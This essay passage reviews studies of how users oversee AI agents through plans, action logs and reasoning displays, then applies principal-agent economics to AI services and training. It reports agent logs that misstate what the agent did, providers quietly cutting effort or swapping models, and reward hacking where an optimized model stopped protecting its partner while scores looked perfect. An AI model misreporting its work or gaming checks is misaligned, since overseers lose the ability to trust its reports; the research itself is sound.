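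Adjusting trust to the task also requires the user to know what the task involves. Sending an email is obviously irreversible, but moving a flight sounds routine. A traveller who would want to approve the cancellation of the old ticket may not realise that the agent could cancel it before buying the new one.

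## Do plans, action histories and replays help people judge an agent?

The traveller could learn from the plan that the agent will cancel the old ticket before buying a new one. Many agents now show a plan before they start and keep records that the user can read during or after the task. Microsoft's experimental web agent, Magentic-UI, offers most of the common aids of this kind. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies of how well people find the agent's mistakes with these aids.

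### What each aid can expose

Before acting, an agent can show a *plan preview*, a list of its intended steps that the user can usually edit. The traveller would see "cancel the Thursday ticket" above "buy the Friday ticket" and could swap them. A plan can expose steps that are missing or in a bad order, but not anything that goes wrong once the agent starts work, such as the flight agent mistaking the error page for a receipt.

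An *approval request* stops the agent just before a risky action. Magentic-UI requests approval before irreversible actions, so the traveller would get a second chance to prevent the early cancellation. The request would also expose the problem with the fare if it mentioned that refunds come only as travel credit, but "Buy the Friday ticket for $372?" leaves that out. Four of the 12 people in the first Magentic-UI study wanted to be able to propose an alternative at this point, not just accept or reject the action.

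The *live view* shows the agent's browser as it works. A traveller watching at the right moment would see the refund page fail. But people hand over tasks partly so they don't have to watch, and eight of the same 12 people wanted to leave the agent running while they did something else.

When the traveller comes back, they find an *action log*, a written list of what the agent did. Magentic-UI groups the actions under the plan's steps and can collapse each group into a short summary. The traveller's log would show that the cancellation came before the purchase. It might also wrongly list the refund claim as filed by the agent.

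A *summary with citations* gives the final answer and links its claims to sources. Clicking on "refundable" would take the traveller to the fare page, which mentions travel credit. Citations can expose a claim that the source doesn't support, but they lead only to sources the agent looked at.

The user can also *replay* the task through screenshots. A screenshot of the refund page would expose the false claim, if the software took one. Magentic-UI takes screenshots at regular intervals, so it can miss a brief event. For their later studies, the researchers had to allow for screenshots taken before a page had loaded.

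The traveller could use these aids to find all three of the flight agent's errors, as long as they open the right one for each error and look in the right place.

### A family trip to the aquarium

The 12 participants in the first study worked for a large technology company and were familiar with agents, but they hadn't used Magentic-UI before. Each had it do three tasks at once: put a Hawaiian pizza in an online shopping cart, collect every tuna appetiser from a recipe site, and work out how much annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium would save a family of two adults and two children, aged 5 and 2, who would visit four times in a year. Participants could edit the plan, take over the browser and try again, so a wrong result was a joint failure of the person and the agent.

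One of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe lists and 10 of 12 aquarium answers were wrong, not counting attempts that ran out of time or hit a technical fault.

The agent had to make several choices to answer the aquarium question, even though it looks like simple arithmetic. For six participants, the agent couldn't find the youth price, so it estimated one. Only three of the six noticed, and none of those three got the right answer. The aquarium's prices also varied by day. Of the three participants who noticed this, one wanted the calculation to use the average price, another the highest and the third the weekend price.

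Residents of Washington state also had separate prices. Only two people noticed that the agent had assumed they lived elsewhere, one because Magentic-UI asked and the other because they were watching at that moment. Both asked for resident prices, but the agent failed to use them. The researchers accepted the agent's default choices unless the participant had asked for something else, so the 10 wrong answers are probably an undercount.

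The agent's assumption about where the family lived seems to have depended on the website's layout. The agent consistently assumed that they lived out of state when it used the aquarium's site, which showed resident prices only to visitors who ticked a box. It consistently assumed that they lived in Washington when it used the Seattle Children's Museum's site, which listed all prices on one page. A user who had carefully checked the museum answer would therefore have been misled about what the agent assumed for the aquarium.

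Most participants complained that the record was wordy or repetitive. Several looked mainly at the final answer, or opened the details only when something in the answer seemed wrong. This saves time when errors are visible in the answer, but readers can't tell from a total alone that it was based on an estimated ticket price. Others noticed a warning sign but ignored it. One participant decided "I'm just gonna trust it" after noticing that the agent wasn't using the official website.

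Another participant noticed that the agent had found only five of the six tuna recipes but accepted the result, thinking five was probably good enough.

### Flowcharts, citations and checklists

If the record is too long, a shorter version might help. In the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried three ways of summarising a finished task. A *flowchart* showed the agent's main actions in order. A *citation summary* explained the answer in a few sentences with links to screenshots. A *specification* listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each one the agent had met. It also listed the agent's assumptions. In the museum membership task, for example, the agent assumed that the family didn't want to bring guests.

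The researchers made all of these by hand from real runs of Magentic-UI and marked the relevant part of each screenshot. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged whether each of nine answers was correct. They could also reply that they didn't have enough information, which counted as correct for some tasks.

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per task |
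|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

With the flowchart, people did worse on wrong answers than they would have by tossing a coin. But the comparison between formats is weak. Each format had its own three tasks, so the flowchart may have had the harder ones. The percentages also correspond to only 9, 12 and 15 correct judgments out of 23. And people spent about a third longer with the specification, which might explain some of its advantage.

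Bayes' rule gives an idea of how much such a judgment is worth. Suppose the traveller starts out 80% sure that an answer is right, reads a summary and decides to accept it. If people with a flowchart accept 92% of right answers and 61% of wrong ones, the traveller should now be about 86% sure. That is no better than the quick glance at the airline's app in the earlier invented example. With the specification, where people accepted all the right answers and 35% of the wrong ones, the figure is 92%. (This treats every misjudged wrong answer as accepted, although some people may have replied that they couldn't tell.)

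### Why a sensible process misled people

Six of the 12 participants said they had accepted a wrong answer because the process seemed reasonable. One wrote, "The steps it followed from the plan seem logical". Another thought they would have followed a similar process.

But an agent can carry out a sensible step badly. A flowchart of the aquarium task might show that the agent opened the ticket page, found the prices, added up the cost of tickets for four visits and subtracted the cost of the passes. The same boxes could appear whether the agent had read the youth price or estimated it. When right and wrong runs produce nearly the same flowchart, a sensible-looking flowchart is hardly any evidence that the answer is right.

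Seeing the process can still help people notice a missing step. One participant rejected an answer because the agent had never checked whether a reviewer had a child, which was part of the question. Others became suspicious when the agent took a route they wouldn't have taken. People can catch errors in the plan this way, but many of the agent's errors were in the execution.

With the specification, readers compare the result with what the user wanted instead of judging whether the steps make sense. It can also include things that don't appear in a list of actions, such as information the agent looked for and didn't find. One participant ranked it first for this reason, and said the other formats gave a false impression of confidence. Some people found the specification disconnected from what the agent had done, and they went back to the full record more often with it (eight times, against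 four for the flowchart and two for citations). That may have helped, if the missing context made them look harder.

Showing evidence also misled four participants, who accepted wrong answers because the screenshots seemed to support them. One wrote that there was evidence for every criterion they could think of, but an agent can go wrong on a criterion that the reader has also overlooked. Another complained that citations let people check the sources the agent used but not the ones it ignored.

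Participants ranked the full Magentic-UI record last of the formats for general preference, but the eight who also ranked the formats for checking put it first because it had the most detail. A developer would probably shorten the record after asking users what they like, but keep it after asking what they need for checking.

### Faster and more confident, but no more accurate

The third study combined the most promising pieces in one interface. It kept the full record and added requirements and assumptions, each linked to the passage or screenshot behind it. A green tick marked requirements the agent had met, a yellow question mark those for which it hadn't found the information, and a red cross those it had contradicted.

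Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the plain record. Half the answers in each set were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer, could use the web freely and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Unlike the second study, this one balanced the order of the interfaces and tasks across participants, so its comparison is fairer.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the differences as Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. They treat 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

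| | Plain record | New interface | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% | 0.18 |
| Time to judge an answer | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 |
| Time when the person found the error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 |
| Confidence, all answers | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 |
| Confidence when the person missed the error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 |

The small gain in accuracy came from rejecting fewer right answers. The averages in the paper imply that people rejected two right answers with the plain record and none with the new interface, and that they found 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each.

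The change in confidence is more worrying. With the plain record, people who accepted an answer were more confident when it was right (5.05) than when it was wrong (3.64), so a user who acted only on confident judgments would have avoided some of the errors. With the new interface this difference disappeared, because confidence fell to 4.71 for right answers and rose to 4.82 for wrong ones.

The green ticks may be partly responsible. The researchers gave a requirement a tick whenever the agent's record said that the agent had met it, even if this was false. This kept the interface from revealing information the agent didn't have, but it also made some of the agent's mistakes look confirmed. People also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic. Nine of the 12 did this, and some of them missed an error elsewhere in the same task.

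The study had so few participants that none of these effects is certain. The 95% interval for the speedup in finding errors includes zero, and the interval for the increase in confidence on missed errors runs from 0.01 to 1.88. Several judgments came from the same person, which adds to the uncertainty. Many participants also used the browser to do the task themselves, so they depended less on either interface than a busy user would.

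### Editing the plan and approving the steps

People might judge an agent better if they took part in its work instead of reviewing it afterwards. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people recruited online. An agent did six everyday tasks in a simulation, such as exchanging currency, setting an alarm and planning a trip to Japan. One group could edit the plan, another could approve or change each action, a third could do both, and a fourth could do neither. Everyone said whether they trusted the plan to lead to a correct outcome, and later whether they trusted the execution.

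The plans for three of the tasks had flaws, and the plans for the other three were perfect by the researchers' standards. Trust counted as calibrated when a person trusted a perfect plan or distrusted a flawed one. Depending on the task and the group, 75% to 97% of people did this on perfect plans, but only 3% to 27% did on flawed ones. All four groups averaged about 50%, the same as someone who trusts every plan. Letting people edit the plan didn't raise the average.

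The scoring was somewhat harsh on people who thought the plan for paying off a credit card could work. The plan counted as flawed, but an agent that followed it without help still completed the task correctly 78% of the time.

The plan for exchanging currency was worse, because following it unchanged never worked. The plan put two transactions in one step, but the software could carry out only one action per step, so it skipped a transaction. The plan made sense as English, so people had to remember a rule from the tutorial to spot the problem. People who could edit the plan completed the task in 10% to 13% of cases.

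Editing also damaged good plans. The alarm task ended correctly for 89% to 95% of the people who had to accept the original plan, but for only 75% to 82% of those who could change it.

When planning a trip to Japan, the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't fit the request. Letting people approve or stop each action raised the success rate from about 5% to about 23%, but most of them still ended up with a wrong result. Across all six tasks, the agent reached a correct result 54% of the time with no human involvement and 56% of the time with people involved in both stages.

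Taking part required more mental effort from people and made them less confident, unlike the interface in the third Magentic-UI study. Lower confidence would be useful if people felt it mainly when something was wrong, but He and colleagues also found no improvement in how well people's trust in the execution was calibrated.

Even someone who judged every plan perfectly would often have been wrong about the result, because the agent failed the task in 235 of the 717 cases where its plan was perfect, or about a third. Nearly all of these failures came from a wrong detail, such as an incorrect amount or date, or from an action the software couldn't carry out. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model, so current agents would probably carry out a good plan more reliably. That would make the plan a better guide to the result, but it wouldn't make people better at spotting a bad plan.

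### Checking a spreadsheet step by step

Sabouri and colleagues argue that users should participate more closely. Their spreadsheet agent, PISTA, pauses whenever it changes data or formulas, or makes a decision that affects later steps. At each pause it shows the formula, the cells it reads from and a short explanation. The user can ask a question, correct that step or try an alternative in a separate branch without losing the original.

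Sixteen people, mostly graduate students, did one financial task with PISTA and another with a plain version that made all its changes at once and wrote a summary.

| | Plain agent | PISTA |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements completed | 50% | 53% |
| Issues found per session | 1.75 | 2.12 |
| Points in the person's explanation of the work | 2.94 | 4.38 |
| Average length of a correction | 28 words | 13 words |

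The clearest benefits were that people could explain more of what the agent had done and why (p = 0.015), and could fix one step instead of describing the whole task again. The number of issues rose only slightly, and that count includes some that PISTA itself pointed out. The finished spreadsheets were about equally good.

The paper concludes that people should take part in the work as it happens, because later review misses errors. But the plain agent lacked both the pauses and the explanations, so the study can't show whether the timing or the information helped. Separating the two would have required a third group that read the same explanations and formulas after the agent had finished.

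Participants trusted PISTA more, which Sabouri and colleagues say was "not because it was more accurate" but because participants had been present while it worked. One participant said that, as a result, they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" in checking. Sabouri and colleagues think the conditions for calibrated trust were there because people could inspect each step. But they didn't measure whether trust was higher when the spreadsheet was right, so people could instead have become complacent.

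### Reading the model's reasoning

Some AI systems show their reasoning as well as, or instead of, their actions. Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, tested whether seeing this reasoning helps people judge their own work. Their experiment is the largest of these, with 559 participants in the United States and a plan registered in advance. Each person solved ten logic problems like those in the American law school admission test, with help from a chat assistant that got exactly half of them right. Some saw only its answers, some also saw a summary of its reasoning, and some saw the full reasoning before they could ask for the answer.

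| What people saw | Problems solved | Their own estimate | Trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.18 | 7.92 | 3.61 |
| Summary and answer | 6.11 | 8.07 | 3.83 |
| Full reasoning, then answer | 5.46 | 7.91 | 3.80 |

People in every group thought they had solved about eight problems. Those who saw the full reasoning overestimated themselves most, but only because they had solved fewer. They scored about half a standard deviation lower than the answer-only group.

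This drop is hard to interpret because the full-reasoning group used a different model. OpenAI's GPT-5 showed only summaries of its reasoning, so the researchers used the smaller gpt-oss-20b for that group. They chose problems on which both models scored equally, but one model may still have written more clearly or persuasively than the other. The other two groups are easier to compare because both used GPT-5. Between those groups, adding a summary raised trust but barely changed the number of problems solved.

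Neither kind of reasoning helped people tell their right answers from their wrong ones. Whatever they had seen, they were only 5 to 7 points more confident on a 100-point scale when they were right than when they were wrong. In the full-reasoning group, 35% said they had used the model as their main source of answers, and about 21% said they had worked out their own answer first and then compared it with the model's.

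Everything needed to solve a logic problem is in the question, so the model's reasoning contains no new facts. But a record of an agent's work can include facts the user has no other way of knowing, such as whether a cancellation came before or after a purchase. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how fluent text affects people than of how useful an action log is.

### Does the record match what happened?

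An agent's log can be wrong. In the first Magentic-UI study, one participant added garlic puffs and fries to the pizza order. The log recorded that the agent had put three items in the cart, but the cart in the browser held only two. The participant read the log carefully and believed it, and would have had to look at the cart to catch the error.

Many logs mix two kinds of record. Software can automatically store each click, command and response, regardless of how the agent interprets them. The agent can also describe its own actions, and its mistakes about the world can then enter the log. Checking a result against such a description doesn't verify it, because the description is part of the agent's own report. If the agent says it booked a flight, a screenshot or the airline's list of bookings is better evidence.

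Sometimes the process is part of the result. A spreadsheet formula performs the calculation it describes, so the user can see how the numbers were produced even if the explanation next to it is wrong. If one formula fills 500 cells, the user can check the formula once instead of inspecting every cell. Few tasks outside spreadsheets and programming leave a record that is this easy to check.

A model's account of its reasoning is harder to check than an account of its actions, because screenshots don't show the computation that produced an answer. Fernandes and colleagues cite several studies which found that the reasoning a model writes out can differ from that computation. Participants in their experiment gave the full reasoning an average of 81 out of 100 for how well it matched the model's answer, but an explanation written to fit the answer would match it too.

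None of these experiments measured how often agents' logs are false. The pizza order shows that a log can be false and that a careful reader can believe it, but one case isn't enough to estimate the rate.

### Should users see more?

An advocate of visibility can point out that no one could discover the early cancellation without some record of the steps. The trip to Japan went better when people could step in, and PISTA's users understood their spreadsheets better. When the result is clearly bad, a record is also the only way to find out where the task went wrong.

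The opposing view is that seeing an agent's process mostly reassures people. PISTA's users and the readers of reasoning summaries both became more trusting, but their results improved little or not at all. The robot that explained its detour also kept more of its teammates' trust before they knew how the detour would end. This is a problem when trust rises as much for bad work as for good. In the third Magentic-UI study, people's confidence rose for the wrong answers they accepted and fell slightly for the right ones.

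A third position is that a record helps when it ties each claim to evidence the user can easily check. Sabouri and colleagues cite research by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which explanations that made checking easier reduced people's overreliance on AI. The specification's good result in the second Magentic-UI study fits this position. But the final interface linked its claims to evidence even more closely, and people found the same number of errors as before.

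The evidence behind those links came from the agent's own run, and the ticks came from its own account. A link to the page where the agent found a price helps people check that price, but it doesn't help them spot a cheaper ticket that the agent never looked for or a requirement that it wrongly reported as met. A stronger test would show a tick only when something outside the agent's account confirmed what it reported. For the traveller, the software would have to find the refund claim in the airline's records before showing a tick beside the refund. Automatic monitors could do some of this checking.

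The test would also need more people. With 24 wrong answers per interface, an interface would need to raise the share of errors people find from 54% to about 90% for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a rise to 65% would take about 310 wrong answers per interface, even if every judgment were independent.

A rise of that size would be worth more than the time the new interface saved. The invented agent from earlier gets 5% of its results wrong, and each error costs $500. If a user catches 54% of the errors, as the Magentic-UI participants did, checking saves about $14 per task and takes four minutes, which cost $4 at $60 an hour. The new interface saved 12 seconds per answer, or 20 cents. Catching 65% of the errors would save another $2.70 per task.

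## What does the economics of hidden action say about delegating to AI?

Checking an agent's work takes time, so users will leave much of it unchecked. Employers and insurers have a similar problem with people, and economists have a theory of how to pay for work that nobody can watch. The person who wants the job done is the *principal*, as in Brownback and Kuhn's dice game, and the person who does it is the worker. A *hidden action* is anything the worker does that the principal can't observe. It creates *moral hazard*, the worker's incentive to do less than the principal wants or to do something different.

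Insurance is a classic case of hidden action. Holmstrom (2018), in his Nobel lecture, counts a 1971 study of insurance contracts by Spence and Zeckhauser among the early work on the problem. A driver whose policy covers every loss has less reason to drive carefully, and the insurer sees the accident but not the driving. One remedy is a deductible, the part of each loss that the driver pays.

### How pay should depend on results

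The standard model comes from *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979). A worker chooses how much effort, *a*, to put in. Effort and luck together produce an outcome, *x*, which is worth money to the principal. The principal sees *x* but not *a*, and pays the worker *w*(*x*). The worker dislikes both effort and risk. If the principal doesn't mind risk, the best pay satisfies:

1/u'(w(x)) = λ + μ × f_a(x|a)/f(x|a)

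- u' is the value to the worker of one more dollar. It falls as pay rises, so the left side of the equation goes up with pay.
- f(x|a) is the probability of outcome *x* when effort is *a*, and f_a is how much that probability changes with a little more effort. Their ratio is positive for outcomes that effort makes more likely and negative for those it makes less likely.
- λ sets the general level of pay, which has to be high enough for the worker to take the job.
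- μ determines how strongly pay responds to the outcome. Holmstrom proves that it is above zero when effort is hidden.

If the principal could see effort, the last term would be unnecessary. In a lecture note from MIT OpenCourseWare that covers this full-information case, a principal who doesn't mind risk pays the worker the same amount whatever the result, provided the worker makes the agreed effort.

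Pay should depend on what an outcome shows about effort, not on how much the outcome is worth. If a natural disaster destroys a crop, the loss is huge but isn't evidence of how hard the farm workers worked, so it shouldn't reduce their pay.

Hidden effort causes losses even under the best contract. In Holmstrom's example, a repairman's pay depends on how long a machine runs before it breaks down. With the numbers Holmstrom chose, the repairman puts in half the effort he would if the owner could see it. The owner could get more effort by tying pay more closely to running time, but pay would then also depend more on luck, and the repairman would want compensation for the extra risk.

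### When is an extra signal worth using?

The principal may also see a second signal, *y*, such as a supervisor's note or an agent's log. The ratio in the formula then becomes f_a(x,y|a)/f(x,y|a). Sometimes the probability splits into two factors, only one of which contains effort:

f(x,y|a) = g(x,y) × h(x,a)

The ratio f_a/f is the derivative of ln f with respect to effort. Since ln f = ln g + ln h, and g doesn't change with effort, the derivative leaves only:

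f_a/f = h_a/h

The right side doesn't contain *y*, so the best pay doesn't depend on *y*. If the probability can't be split this way, the ratio varies with *y*, and a contract that uses *y* can make both parties better off. By the *informativeness principle*, an extra signal is worth using unless the outcome already contains all the signal's information about effort.

Holmstrom illustrates this with a machine that can also break down because of a part the repairman doesn't maintain. If the owner can find out which part failed, the repairman should be paid more when it wasn't one he maintains. By the same reasoning, the principals in Brownback and Kuhn's dice game should have ignored the die, because they already knew what the helper had done.

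Even a very noisy signal can be useful. Holmstrom concludes that casual supervision can benefit both sides as long as it costs nothing, but the principle doesn't show how large the benefit is. If checking is expensive, the principal can check at random or only after a bad outcome. With AI agents, checking only after bad outcomes misses false successes, because they look like good outcomes.

Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2018), in *The Informativeness Principle Without the First-Order Approach*, point out that Holmstrom's condition relies on a mathematical shortcut, which assumes that a contract that deters slightly lower effort also deters every other kind of shirking. That assumption may fail for AI services, where the hidden choice can be a large change, such as replacing a strong model with a weak one.

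### An invented example: careful and quick runs

A company runs an AI agent for its customers. A careful run costs the company $0.80 in computing and succeeds 90% of the time. A quick run costs $0.20 and succeeds 70% of the time. Customers can't tell which kind of run they got and pay only for successes.

At a price of *b* dollars per success, the company earns 0.9*b* − 0.80 from a careful run and 0.7*b* − 0.20 from a quick one. The careful run earns at least as much only if 0.2*b* is at least 0.60, so the price must be at least $3. At $3, the customer pays an average of $2.70 per task for work that costs the company $0.80.

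Now let half of all failures look like successes. Careful runs seem to succeed 95% of the time and quick runs 85%. The gap between them has halved, so the price must double to $6. In general:

price per apparent success = extra cost of care / (difference in success rates × share of failures that show)

If only one failure in ten shows, the price has to reach $30.

A log can bring the price down if the company can't fake it. Suppose the agent's software records a final check in 90% of careful runs and 30% of quick ones, whether or not the run succeeds. The customer, who can again see every failure, pays only when the task succeeds and the log contains the check. The company then gets paid for 81% of careful runs and 21% of quick ones, so a price of $1 is enough to make careful runs worthwhile for it. But if the company can make the entry appear in 90% of quick runs too, the price rises to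 $3.33, and the customer pays $2.70 per task on average, the same as without a log.

| What the customer can see | Price | Average payment per task | Care is worth buying if a success is worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the run was careful | $0.80 per careful run | $0.80 | $3.00 |
| All failures | $3.00 per success | $2.70 | $12.50 |
| Half of all failures | $6.00 per apparent success | $5.70 | $27.50 |
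| All failures, and a log the company can't fake | $1.00 per success with a logged check | $0.81 | $3.05 |

The last column compares a careful run with a quick one bought at its cost of $0.20. A customer who values a success at $10 would want a careful run if the care were visible. If payment can depend only on results, that customer is better off with quick runs, even though a careful run would create more value than it costs.

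These figures assume that the company loses only the payment when a run fails. Harris and Raviv (1979) found that monitoring a worker who doesn't mind risk gains nothing, because the worker can bear all of it. Here, the company could pay the customer $1.90 before each task and collect $3 per success. It would still prefer careful runs, and the customer's net cost would fall to $0.80. An ordinary customer probably couldn't get such terms. In *The Value of Informativeness for Contracting*, Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2014) assume, as the example does, that workers don't mind risk but can lose only a limited amount, because this assumption makes the value of a better signal easier to calculate.

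### Work shifts to what is measured

The worker in Holmstrom's model chooses only how hard to work. But most jobs have several parts, and some are easier to measure than others. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, showed that strong rewards for the measured parts can draw effort away from the rest. For example, teachers who are paid for test scores may teach less of what the tests leave out.

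Suppose a company runs a coding agent and is paid only for passing tests. If it can spend computing time either on passing the tests or on making the code easy to maintain, the payment gives it no reason to do the second, and a larger payment for passing tests would make this problem worse.

Recruiting is another example. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) describes Amazon guidance that suggests paying an AI recruiting service one amount for each successful candidate screened and another for each hire. Under that contract, the service loses nothing by rejecting good candidates, as long as it finds enough others. The employer may never learn that the rejected candidates were good, because their quality is a credence quality.

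One of Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedies is to weaken rewards, or even pay a fixed wage, when an important part of the job can't be measured. That works if the worker will do a reasonable job without a bonus, as many people do. It is less promising for a company that keeps whatever it saves on computing. With a fixed fee per task, the company in the invented example would always choose the quick run.

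### When watching the worker backfires

If results are a poor measure, the principal could watch the work itself. Prat (2005) showed in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* that watching can make the work worse when the worker cares about looking competent.

In his example, an expert chooses action 0 or 1 and succeeds if the choice matches the state of the world, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Half the experts are good and half are bad, and they don't know which they are. Each gets a private hint about the state. If the state is 1, a good expert's hint is always right. In every other case, the hint is no better than a coin toss. The expert's only aim is to make the principal think they are good.

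If the principal sees only whether the choice succeeded, a success raises the chance that the expert is good from 50% to 60%, and a failure lowers it to 40%. The expert therefore wants to succeed, follows the hint, and succeeds 5 times in 8.

If the principal also sees the choice, the expert has a reason to ignore the hint. Good experts get the hint "1" more often than bad ones, so choosing 1 looks clever. If experts followed their hints, the principal would rate them like this:

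| True state | Chance the expert is good after choosing 1 | After choosing 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 0% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |

Choosing 1 never looks worse than choosing 0 and sometimes looks much better, so an expert with the hint "0" would choose 1 anyway. In the principal's best remaining equilibrium, all experts make the same choice regardless of their hints. They succeed half the time, and the principal learns nothing about which experts are good.

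This doesn't contradict Holmstrom, because his principal can commit in advance to a contract that uses every signal, while Prat's expert is motivated only by reputation. Prat also finds that watching does no harm, and helps the principal judge ability, when neither choice looks much cleverer than the other. Watching is less dangerous when the consequences are easy to see, because an expert who ignores a good hint will probably fail visibly. The danger is therefore greatest for work whose errors stay hidden, which is also where users would most like to see the steps.

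Prat cites evidence from finance that fits his theory. Pension funds, whose professional investors discuss strategy with the managers, did worse than mutual funds, whose investors mostly look at yearly returns. The two kinds of fund may also differ in other ways.

### Contracts for AI services

Many AI companies charge by the *token*, a word or piece of a word that a model reads or writes. Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning*, warn that this rewards needlessly long answers and that clients can't see much of an agent's work. In the invented example, a company that charges twice its computing cost makes a profit of $0.20 on a quick run, $0.80 on a careful one and $2 on a padded one that costs $2. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen note that a company charging a fixed monthly fee, by contrast, can save money by settling for lower quality.

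The company can also use a cheaper model than the customer expects. A bad answer doesn't prove that it did, because good models sometimes fail too. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) cites a public leaderboard on which Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded 61% of the time and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet 50%, while Opus cost about 3.4 times as much to run. By the formula above, Opus is the more profitable choice only if the payment per success is more than about 6.4 times the cost of an Opus run.

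Customers can reduce their bill by choosing which answers to inspect more closely. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen report an experiment by Saig and colleagues, which used data on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o to design a contract that makes the best of the three the most profitable for the provider to use. The customer sees the length of each answer for free and can pay to compare it with a reference answer from GPT-4 Turbo, a costly model. Under the best contract, the customer pays $0.03 for a long answer without further checks, but inspects short answers and pays $0.47 for those that pass. This left the customer 14% better off than the best simpler contract. The models are old, but the contract is a working example of the conditional checks Holmstrom described.

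Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, let the company make two hidden choices, which model to use and how many tokens to spend. The customer offers a share, α, of the value of the result. Quality rises with the number of tokens, *x*, but levels off:

quality = M × (1 − e^(−kx))

M is the best accuracy the model can reach, and k is how quickly it gets there. If a token costs *c*, spending tokens starts to pay only when α exceeds τ = c/(Mk). Above that, the most profitable number of tokens is ln(α/τ)/k. (The full model adds the tokens that a model uses before it can give any answer.)

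As the customer pays a larger share, the company at first uses more tokens from the cheaper model, then switches to the better one at some threshold. For two small Llama models on mathematics problems, the threshold was 37%. On the paper's fitted figures, a customer who pays 14% gets about 43% accuracy from the cheaper model. Raising the share to just under 37% increases accuracy only to about 47%, but at 37% it jumps to about 70%. The customer should therefore pay either 14% or 37%, and 37% is the better deal.

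Sreenivas and Larson also had a learning program play the company. It switched models at a share of 41%, close to the predicted 37%, and results for other pairs of models were mostly similar. This confirms that a profit-maximising program can find the predicted strategy, but not that real companies behave this way. The researchers set the token prices themselves, mostly so that a switch would occur, and the customer could measure accuracy for free.

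Customers can usually cancel an AI service at any time, a complication that Velasevic and colleagues study and most contract theory leaves out. If a customer wants one task done, pays per success and leaves after the first, the company gets one payment however many attempts it needs. In the invented example, a success costs the company about $0.89 on average with careful runs (0.80/0.90) and $0.29 with quick ones (0.20/0.70). Quick runs are more profitable at any price, so the $3 payment no longer gives the company a reason to choose careful ones.

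Paying the company a large sum only if every task succeeds also doesn't work if the customer leaves after the first failure, because the record then always ends in a failure and the company never gets paid.

To avoid both problems, Velasevic and colleagues base payment on a running statistical test that compares how likely the whole record would be with the better service and with the cheaper one. With the invented figures, each success is 1.29 times as likely from a careful run as from a quick one (0.9/0.7), and each failure is a third as likely (0.1/0.3). A record of nine successes and one failure is therefore only about 3.2 times as likely from careful runs as from quick ones. The harder it is to tell the two services apart, the more money the customer has to set aside. The customer still needs to know which tasks really succeeded.

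### Does the analogy hold for a model?

The company that runs an AI agent fits the theory well, because it has costs and profits and knows things its customers don't. It can also lose its reputation, but only through failures that customers discover. The model itself earns no wage and saves no money by working less.

Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen acknowledge that they partly conflate agents with the companies that provide them. They argue that a model may take on the company's priorities by design or through training. As evidence, they cite a drop in how well Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, handled complex engineering tasks. Claude Code's creator attributed the drop to letting the model decide how long to think and setting its default effort at a middle level. These changes saved tokens and time, and Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen believe they also raised profits. But people at the company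 made the changes, so the case is better evidence about the company's incentives than about the model's.

Telling a model about rewards doesn't seem to make it work harder. In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) ran two models on 60 tasks with checkable results, for 240 runs in all. Incentive wording in the prompt had no detectable effect on success, though an experiment of this size could miss a small one. A policy that gave the agent more computing resources raised success on the hardest kind of task from 60% to 100%, at nearly five times the cost.

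Models can follow a payoff when it is part of the problem they have to solve. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026), a model could either keep a small reward or give it up to look up a danger facing its partner. Looking it up always helped the team, but the model itself gained only if its share of the team's reward was large enough. GPT-5.6 Sol never looked up the danger when its share was just too small and always did when its share was just large enough. Claude Fable 5 understood the payoffs equally well but looked up the danger in 98% of the cases where doing so left it worse off. A theory that assumes self-interest would predict GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour but not Claude Fable 5's.

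### Rewarding results or steps in training

The reward a model gets in training is a closer parallel to pay. Training strengthens whatever behaviour led to the reward, whether or not the model wants the reward. If the reward depends on whether a result passes a check, training can favour behaviour that passes the check without doing the task well.

Malenfant found something similar with a program that rewrites a model's instructions to raise its score. The program raised the team's success with Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 from 22% to 100%, but the share of cases in which the model looked up the danger fell from 51% to 0.3%. In these games, the option that looked best was always the dangerous one, and the new instructions relied on this pattern. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant removed the pattern and to zero when he reversed it. Someone who saw only the scores would have thought the model had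 become perfect at protecting its partner.

In training, *outcome supervision* rewards the final result, while *process supervision* rewards individual steps. Early comparisons used mathematics problems. Uesato and colleagues (2022) found that the two methods produced similar numbers of wrong answers, but that rewarding only the result left more faulty reasoning behind correct answers. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained one model to score steps and another to score results, then used each to pick the best of many solutions. The model that scored steps picked a correct solution for 78% of problems, compared with 72% for the model that scored results.

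Process supervision hasn't become the standard method, though. DeepSeek trained its R1 model (2025) mainly on whether final answers were right, and listed step-by-step rewards among its unsuccessful attempts. Steps are hard to define and to check for correctness, and a model can learn to exploit the judge.

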